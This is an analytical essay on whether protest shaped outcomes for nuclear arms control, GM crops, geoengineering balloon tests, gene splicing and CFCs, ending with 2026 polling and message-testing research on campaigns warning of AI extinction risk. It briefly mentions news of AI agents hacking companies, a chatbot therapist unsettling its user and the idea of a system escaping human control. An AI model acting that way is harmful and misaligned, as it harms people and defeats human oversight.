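If protest helped produce the zero option, European protesters deserve most of the credit, because Reagan announced the offer seven months before the New York march. The American movement probably had more effect through Congress, where members demanded serious negotiations in return for funding the MX missile.

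Other historians emphasize Reagan's own role. Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, and notes that in 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. The political scientist Beth Fischer thinks Reagan had a genuine change of heart in late 1983. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, Fischer attributes this to a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and *The Day After*. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". The film may have influenced policy more through its effect on Reagan than through its effect on the other 100 million viewers, although he still deployed the missiles in Europe.

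The case for military strength is that the Soviet Union had little reason to give up its SS-20s until NATO had missiles to trade for them. Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American power had forced them to disarm, but leaders rarely admit to giving in. Gorbachev told colleagues in 1987 that dropping his demand would be a response to world public opinion, which Wittner takes as further evidence that protest worked.

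The dates suggest that Gorbachev made the most difference to when the treaty came. Reagan had signed no nuclear arms treaty in four years of protest and negotiation, but signed this one less than three years after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Protest had still helped lead to the zero option proposal, and the American deployment meant that both sides had missiles to remove. The review *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018) describes a book by William Knoblauch that takes a similar middle position, holding neither that activists forced Reagan into arms control nor that they failed. The two governments never agreed to the freeze itself.

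### Why the movement shrank

The movement lost strength after 1984, but the number of nuclear weapons in the world kept rising until about 1986, when it exceeded 60,000. A single bomb could still destroy a city, as campaigners' maps had illustrated, so people were no safer in that sense.

War had come to seem less likely. In January 1984 Reagan said that he wanted to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and arms talks resumed the following year. Unemployment had also fallen to about 7% by the 1984 election. Wittner adds that media coverage of the freeze dropped rapidly after 1983.

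Maar blames politicians who adopted the freeze and then weakened it. Maar also blames the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Reagan's March 1983 plan for missile defence, which offered hope of safety without having to trust the Soviet Union. Yet polls in 1983 showed no fall in support for a freeze, so Star Wars may have made the issue seem less urgent without changing many people's minds.

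Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, endorsed the freeze and lost the 1984 election heavily, which many people saw as a defeat for the movement. Cortright, who led the disarmament group SANE at the time, thinks talk of a collapse is exaggerated. SANE's membership continued to grow, and Congress later cut off money for nuclear tests. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

### Living memory or organisation?

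Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction rarely mobilise people, but that antinuclear campaigners succeeded because there were images of Hiroshima and because millions of people in 1983 could still remember the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. If such memories were essential, the freeze is a poor model for campaigns about unprecedented dangers.

Some people must have supported the freeze without remembering the Second World War. Someone who was ten when it ended was 47 in 1982, and more than half of Americans had been born after it. Peterson notes that baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, were the largest age group in the movement. Even among older Americans, few had lived through an air raid.

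Memories of the Second World War also do not explain the timing of the protests or the differences between countries. The war was more recent in 1975, when far fewer people were protesting against nuclear weapons. France had been occupied and bombed, but its peace movement was much weaker than those in Britain and West Germany. France was not due to receive any of the new missiles, and its main parties supported the country's own nuclear weapons.

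Memory may still have affected what the danger meant to people. According to Becker-Schaum, the missile debate in West Germany was partly an attempt to come to terms with the country's past. Photographs and schoolbooks had also made Hiroshima familiar to people born after the war.

The freeze spread largely through existing organisations. Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Most large religious bodies, 25 national trade unions and more than 370 city councils had endorsed the freeze by November 1983. Catholic bishops called for an agreement in almost the same words as the freeze proposal. These institutions gave the campaign meeting places and respectability, and town councils could vote on the freeze without anyone having to build a new organisation. One White House adviser warned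 that clergy would give the movement moral weight, and others suggested using the issue of abortion to divide its Catholic supporters.

Activism was weaker in the South than in the North and West, although Southerners had no less reason to remember the war. This counts against memory as the main explanation. This regional difference does not show that churches were decisive, since the South had plenty of them. However, many Southern churches were conservative, and the region generally favoured military spending more.

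Churches and unions also existed in 1975, so organisation alone explains the timing no better than memory does. The new factors were a simple proposal, a president who seemed willing to risk war and, in Europe, a date for the missiles' arrival. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 did not add to public fear because it was still secret.

The freeze shows that people will mobilise against a catastrophe they have never experienced. It is weaker evidence that they will mobilise against a danger nobody has demonstrated. Campaigners in 1982 had to convince people that a nuclear war might happen, but hardly anyone doubted that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city.

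## Opposition without a proven harm

A strong political response to a technology does not require a demonstrated harm. Governments, universities or companies restricted genetically modified crops, solar geoengineering, gene splicing and ozone-depleting gases before anyone had shown that any of them had injured a person. Their opponents had no event comparable to Hiroshima, which supporters of a nuclear freeze could cite.

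### GM crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. In 1996 American farmers began growing soybeans that Monsanto had modified to survive a weedkiller, and the first shipments reached Europe that autumn. In 1999 several European governments were refusing to approve any new GM crop. The European Union (EU) approved none between October 1998 and May 2004, although nobody had found a case of illness caused by GM food.

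Two scares over GM crops came too late to have started the opposition, because Austria and Luxembourg had banned a GM maize in early 1997. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, but the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work flawed. In 1999 an American laboratory study found that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch caterpillars, though field research later put the risk close to zero.

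A more likely influence was BSE, or "mad cow disease", although it has nothing to do with genetic modification. On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. After the admission, officials were telling the same shoppers that GM food was safe. BSE had also shown that a disease could take years to appear after an ordinary meal, and people who had learned this would not have been much reassured that GM food had not yet hurt anyone.

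Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. BSE (mad cow disease) cannot fully explain this opposition, because Greece had hardly any infected cattle but was the most opposed of the three countries.

Whether shoppers had a choice also mattered. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes, which was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. Exporters mixed the GM soybeans with conventional ones, however, and they ended up unlabelled in a large share of processed food, so shoppers could not avoid them. People tend to dread a risk more when they have not chosen it. Even with its label, the purée lost its buyers as opposition grew. Its sales collapsed, and the supermarkets dropped it in 1999.

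British supermarkets could give in to opponents of GM food at little cost. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 every major supermarket had promised something similar. They could buy conventional soybeans from Brazil for slightly more. Shoppers would not miss GM soy, because its benefits went to farmers, who had less work to do, and to Monsanto, which made a profit.

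Green groups began questioning genetic modification in the 1980s, when few Europeans had heard of it. By the late 1990s they were using "Frankenfood" as a symbol and casting Monsanto as the villain. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, but a leaked survey for the company found that public support was still collapsing. Most of the protests were small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes occupied a Monsanto office and got a great deal of press coverage.

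Campaigners also had allies in government. Green parties had joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU's voting system allowed a minority of countries to do this, so campaigners needed to win over only some governments.

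In the United States, opponents of GM foods faced a single national regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, which had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special label. By 1999 about half of American soybeans were GM, so a ban would have hurt many farmers. The country also found no BSE in its own cattle until December 2003.

In September 2000, American campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, and some people reported allergic reactions, although government tests found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. This came closer to a visible injury than most of what had happened in Europe, yet American farmers kept planting GM crops. By 2018 they grew more than 70 million hectares, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe. A difference in harm does not easily explain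 this contrast, since the crops were much the same. The two continents differ in too many other ways to say which difference was decisive.

### Two balloon experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The best-known method copies volcanic eruptions by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. At full scale, this might disrupt rainfall across whole continents. The two most prominent proposed outdoor tests of geoengineering equipment would have posed almost no physical risk, but neither took place.

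The British geoengineering project SPICE planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a field and pump 150 litres of water up through a hose. Its leader, Matt Watson, described this amount as "2 bath loads" in *Testbed news* (2012). After the team announced the test in September 2011, more than 50 organisations signed a protest letter written by the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies. They feared, among other things, that geoengineering research would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions.

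Some later accounts say that SPICE postponed the test on 26 September, the day the letter came out, and cancelled it the following April. But Watson's own posts give later dates. *Testbed delay* (2011), written on 30 September, says that the delay had been announced the day before, and Watson announced the cancellation on 16 May 2012.

The cause of the halt is also disputed. Nature's *SPICE put on ice* (2011) reports that the ETC Group claimed its letter had halted the project, while Watson credited an independent panel. But the panel worried that the team had not talked enough to environmental groups, so the prospect of opposition may have mattered even if the letter did not.

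Watson gave three reasons for the final cancellation. No international rules existed for such research. Someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and the team learned the details only a year into the work. Proper consultation would take so long that the results would arrive too late to be useful. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, said more bluntly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* that the research council paying for the test had not given permission and the team had "had enough of waiting".

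Harvard University's SCoPEx got no further. It was eventually meant to release less than 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about 20 kilometres up. The research team, the Keutsch Group, proposed a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021. It would have tested propellers, a winch and communications, and released nothing. According to the team, more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019.

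The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, demanded on 24 February 2021 that the flight be called off. The council's summary, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, says the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami. Five weeks later the Swedish Space Corporation dropped the flight, in agreement with Harvard and "under pressure from the Saami Council", according to The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS sun blocking test flight postponed*.

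The whole experiment ended three years later. Harvard's statement, *An Update on SCoPEx* by Shaw and Stock, says that the team had suspended work by August 2023, and the university announced on 18 March 2024 that the lead scientist was no longer pursuing it. The letter very probably stopped the Swedish flight, but its part in the later decision to end the experiment is much less certain.

The objection was largely moral. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) quotes the Saami Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, as saying that solar geoengineering "goes against our world view" that humans should adapt to nature. Another campaigner, the writer Naomi Klein, attacked a "geo clique" of scientists and billionaires, one of whom, Bill Gates, had helped to fund the research. Opposition to SCoPEx united environmentalists and Saami groups, who often disagree because environmentalists tend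 to favour wind farms and wolf protection, both of which can harm Saami reindeer herding.

Consultation might have changed the outcome. As Oksanen points out, Australian researchers carried out a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of a local indigenous organisation, one of whose members observed it. This is only one case, and people may find it easier to accept an experiment that could help a reef they know. Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, says that Harvard set up its advisory committee, which Talati later co-chaired, a few years after the project began.

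Openness also gave opponents something to oppose. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that experiments visible to the public have met strong resistance. In September 2022 an independent researcher in Britain quietly launched a cheap balloon carrying sulphur dioxide, and nobody protested because hardly anybody knew. Harvard, however, had published its plans, including a place and a month. People could observe only the plan, but that seems to have been enough to provoke opposition.

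Both experiments were also easy to give up. They had no customers, and no company stood to lose a large investment.

### Gene splicing and the Cambridge moratorium

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, involves joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group.

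In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the participants ruled out a few entirely. They largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, which made agreement easier.

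No accident had prompted this. The warning was credible because it came from the people who most wanted to do the research. Giving the warning also let them define the problem as containment, which they knew how to solve. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Harvard then wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at the second-highest level of risk. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had feuded with the university for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He held a public hearing in front of television cameras and warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease, or "even a monster". The building that was to house the laboratory had an ant infestation that nobody had managed to get rid of, so residents could easily imagine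 a small organism getting out.

On 7 July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, who heard evidence for months. In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council agreed the next month.

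Regulators soon relaxed controls everywhere. Tests found that the laboratory strain of the bacterium survived poorly in the human gut, and nobody fell ill. Bills for a national law failed in Congress. The NIH began loosening its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. From 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The precautions might explain why nothing went wrong, as with the Y2K repairs. But people still did not fall ill as the NIH withdrew the precautions, which is good evidence that the danger had been small.

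A clean record did much less to reassure Europeans about GM food. One reason may be that the NIH could revise its rules on expert advice, whereas the EU needed agreement from governments that had promised voters they would be strict. Another may be that insulin helped people who knew they needed it. Many Europeans who refused GM soy had no objection to GM medicine.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that a popular group of gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and hard to burn, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

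Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules this way, so small amounts of CFCs could do a lot of damage.

The claim that CFCs destroy ozone was at first only a theory, and nobody had measured any loss. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. By a common rule of thumb, each 1% lost lets through about 2% more harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a 7% loss would mean roughly 14% more. Few people could picture that increase, but they knew about skin cancer, most had been sunburnt, and they kept the supposed cause, CFC spray cans, in their bathroom cabinets.

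Environmental groups publicised the theory, and many Americans stopped buying spray cans before any national law required it. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The federal government banned them in most sprays in 1978. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed, and other propellants cost less than CFCs. Refrigerators had no such easy substitute, and the government did not ban CFCs in them. The gases did the same damage wherever they came from, so the difference in treatment must have had more to do with the alternatives than with the harm.

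DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. It looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, when further regulation no longer seemed likely. The academy's forecast of the eventual ozone loss also kept changing, rising to about 16% in 1979 and falling to between 2% and 4% by 1984.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Newspapers called this the ozone hole, although it is an area of thin ozone that appears each southern spring. Satellite maps made the loss visible as a coloured blot over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lived.

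In March 1985, countries signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs. On 16 September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Research aircraft flying into the hole from Chile that month collected measurements that would point to chlorine, but the results came out only after the signing. The negotiators relied mainly on the general theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The hole had surely made their work seem more urgent, though nobody can say by how much.

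The link to skin cancer made ozone depletion relevant to people's daily lives. President Reagan had a cancerous growth removed from his nose in 1985. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty, an idea that was widely ridiculed. By one estimate, the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States were about $3.5 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its costs were $21 billion. On those figures, the country would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them.

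DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. It had candidate substitutes, which it said it could bring to market in about five years if regulation guaranteed buyers. Popular accounts go too far when they say it already had profitable ones. The new chemicals would cost more than CFCs, so DuPont needed a treaty to sell them, and it was better placed to sell them than most of its competitors.

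In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In Britain, where Friends of the Earth had organised a boycott, the aerosol industry stopped resisting. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They had been willing to halve CFCs on the basis of a theory, but agreed to abolish them only after the evidence had become much stronger.

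### How much did protest matter?

In 2023 the researcher Charlie Harrison compared these movements with several others to see what campaigners against advanced AI could learn from them. Harrison estimated how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, had raised the chance of each outcome. For example, if a ban was 80% likely with protests and 50% likely without them, protest added 30 percentage points.

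| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| British climate policy, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30 to 60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10 to 30 |
| German nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5 to 15 |
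| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These are informed guesses. Harrison spent between two and five hours on most of the cases, and the account of SCoPEx dates the Saami letter a year too late. The GM figure is better supported, since Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on that history and surveyed six experts. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in protests against AI. An early version of the comparison in effect assumed that each outcome was certain once people protested, which made protest look more powerful than it was. Harrison corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been inevitable.

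The ranking of the estimates is more believable than the exact numbers. By these estimates, protest contributed a lot to stopping a university's balloon flight but very little to the CFC rules of 1990, when the evidence was strong and the largest producer had come to support regulation.

A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for cases in which people had restrained a technology. People remember those cases and forget most of the protests that failed. In 1997 campaigners tried to stop NASA from launching the Cassini space probe, which carried plutonium, but NASA launched it anyway. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but the courts did not stop it. In 2020 people who believed that 5G phone signals were dangerous set fire to dozens of British masts, but mobile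 operators kept building their 5G networks.

Those campaigns also had villains and frightening pictures, so neither can be enough for a campaign to succeed. An invented example shows how studying only successes could mislead us. Suppose 10 out of 100 campaigns against technologies with no proven harm succeeded, and that 8 of the 10 successes and 72 of the 90 failures had a clear villain. Campaigns with a villain then succeeded 8 times out of 80, and those without one succeeded 2 times out of 20. Both rates are 10%, so the villain made no difference. Someone who studied only the successes would find a villain in 8 out of 10 and could wrongly conclude that having one helped.

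Some successful campaigns are also forgotten, because once a project has died, people may conclude that it was never practical. Nobody has a full list of campaigns, so it is unclear which bias is larger. Comparisons that include a failed campaign are safer evidence. American campaigners against GM food, for example, had the same target as the Europeans and used much the same slogans, but their regulator had already approved the crops and American farmers were already growing them.

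## Warnings of AI catastrophe and public opinion

Campaigners who warn that AI could end humanity have no past disaster to point to, but by autumn 2026 most Americans shared their worry to some degree. Very few treated it as a political priority. Campaigners disagree about whether to explain the catastrophe more clearly or to talk about more familiar concerns, such as jobs.

### Many worried people, few worried voters

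In September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll that month, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly.

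These polls followed news stories about AI agents hacking companies, but many Americans were already uneasy about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports almost the same figure, 63%, for February.

The questions above all mention AI, whereas Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In autumn 2026, 26% named the government, 17% inflation, 9% immigration and 1% the advancement of computers or technology (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). In the November elections, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

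Gallup's 1% probably understates how many people had AI in mind. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment", and someone who fears extinction might not think of it as a problem facing the country today. But even if the true figure were five times as high, AI would still rank below immigration.

The gap already existed in a 2023 survey cited in *Effective AI Outreach*. In that survey, 22% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. A person can believe that a disaster is fairly likely within 50 years and rarely think about it, especially if there seems to be nothing they can do about it. The two answers can therefore be consistent, although the paper argues that everyone in the 22% ought to be very worried.

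The polls also show that many people's worries differ from those of the campaigners. In Quinnipiac's survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Given four options for AI companies, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop. Quinnipiac found more support, 86%, for the less drastic measure of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down.

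Politicians have little to lose by ignoring a worry that few people vote on. They may still gain by addressing it, because neither American party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In Arnold's terms, this is a large potential preference that someone could activate.

Concern about AI ending humanity may not stay bipartisan for long. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. If the trend continues, Democratic politicians will have more reason to take up the issue and Republican politicians will have less, which would make it harder to pass a law with votes from both parties.

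### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the risk of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

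Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which many people give everything a high mark. On average, each message appeared

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between two messages.

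Jobs ranked first among the message themes, and children second. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests the exact wording mattered little for that theme. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average.

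People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to those about inequality. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### What a forced choice can measure

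A simple way to score such a test is to take the percentage of showings in which people picked a message as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. A message with 35% and 20% would score +15. People pick one message of each kind per question, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. The ranking could therefore be the same whether all 18 messages moved people or none did. Existential risk came last, but its rank does not show whether hearing about it makes people more likely to act than hearing nothing.

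Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to discuss a subject. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average, which was about zero without it. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's average too. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording, but they acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

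An average can also be misleading about protest, which only a small minority ever joins. Suppose that 95 people in 100 find a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, but would not march over it, while the other five find the extinction message so alarming that they would march. The jobs message would easily do better in the test, even though the march would be about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that warnings of mortal danger moved most existing AI safety activists to act, and regard these activists as unusual.

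A survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland supports the idea that the people most likely to act differ from the average person. One group of respondents, labelled "World Guardians", vote and sign petitions more than most people. They were less worried about their own jobs than about society and future generations. Across the whole sample, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships.

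People's choices in a survey may not match what they do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Felstiner and colleagues had noted the same obstacle decades earlier. The theme of jobs did best in the test but may therefore produce little protest, which would fit how little organised protest there has been over AI and jobs.

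Trippenbach and colleagues worked for groups with an interest in the test's result: the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public engagement with AI risk. But they also believe that AI could cause human extinction, so the extinction message coming last was not the most convenient result for them.

They offer three explanations for it: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested these mechanisms on warnings about AI. The first explanation does not fit the nuclear freeze movement well, since its campaigners talked about burns, radiation sickness and human extinction and still drew huge crowds in New York.

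Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies' results differ on jobs, perhaps because one was American and the other British, but extinction came last in both. A better test would send randomly chosen people different invitations to a protest and count who came.

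### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they fear that talk of a distant catastrophe makes people care less about harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

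*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, describes a study in which some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. After reading them, people were still much more worried about problems such as bias and job losses than about catastrophe.

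This result is compatible with the message test, in which warnings of extinction did so badly, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their concern about extinction at 40 out of 100 and their concern about jobs at 70. A headline about extinction raises the first rating to 50 and leaves the second unchanged. Hoes and Gilardi's method would show that the headline increased concern about extinction without reducing concern about jobs. People forced to choose between the two subjects would still favour jobs, because they would still rate that concern higher.

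Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weaken the claim that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They do not rule out that warnings of extinction distract institutions with limited time or space from other harms. If a parliamentary committee has one day for hearings on AI, time spent on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software, and stories about the two compete for space on a newspaper's front page. The experiments also measured concern rather than salience, so they cannot show whether reading about extinction would change anyone's vote.

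### The case for starting with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships, then press for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to laws that require companies to test models before release, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers. These rules would also help detect models that could cause a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this strategy with environmental policy, where separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single lasting agenda.

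They warn that politicians might stop at shallow measures such as age restrictions on chatbots. California's SB 243 so far supports this concern, because its rules for companion chatbots would not help contain a system that had escaped human control.

Britain's Online Safety Act is a more encouraging example. Much of the pressure for it came from the death in 2017 of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. The act, which Parliament passed in 2023, covers many other kinds of harm and gave a regulator broad powers. The government has since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. But the act deals with what people see and do online, which falls far short of controlling the most powerful AI systems.

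A coalition also needs a shared goal. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, people who live near data centers and researchers who fear superintelligence do not yet have such a goal in common.

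Waging Nonviolence (2025) also complains that protests over AI remain local and address specific harms. It gives the example of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. It credits the case with bans in cities such as San Francisco, but San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, the year before the arrest. Detroit's police did agree in 2024 to limit their use of the software, which was a gain for Williams's supporters but had no effect on other kinds of AI.

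### The case for warning of catastrophe directly

Campaigners who prefer to speak plainly about extinction argue that the reason people mobilise affects what they win. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities. A company can meet that demand by running equally powerful AI somewhere else, and a union contract can protect writers without slowing AI research. Another consideration is candour, since people who joined a campaign about electricity bills might feel used if they discovered that its leaders mainly cared about something else.

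Advocates of explicit warnings about AI catastrophe draw their best evidence from ControlAI, a campaign group that tells politicians directly that AI could cause human extinction. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support stronger AI safety measures.

The two houses of Parliament have more than 1,400 members, however, so a hundred supporters are about 7% at most. Signing a statement is also easy for a politician, and Britain had still not passed a dedicated AI law by December 2026. ControlAI did not test whether briefing a second group of politicians about jobs or children would have worked better.

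ControlAI's success is consistent with the message tests, because a politician in a private meeting can hear the whole argument and raise objections, while a survey respondent sees a sentence or two. Plain warnings may therefore work well on legislators and poorly on the wider public. Some groups are trying to give the public a longer argument too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining how AI could wipe out humankind. Their followers already trust them, which may matter as much as the message.

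PauseAI US, the American branch of the campaign, combines the two approaches. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they support a pause. This condition keeps the campaign from winning a policy it doesn't want, but it excludes people who want only cheaper electricity. De Simone also called a pause "broadly popular", but support depends on what pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac's poll, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it.

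### Doubts about any mass movement

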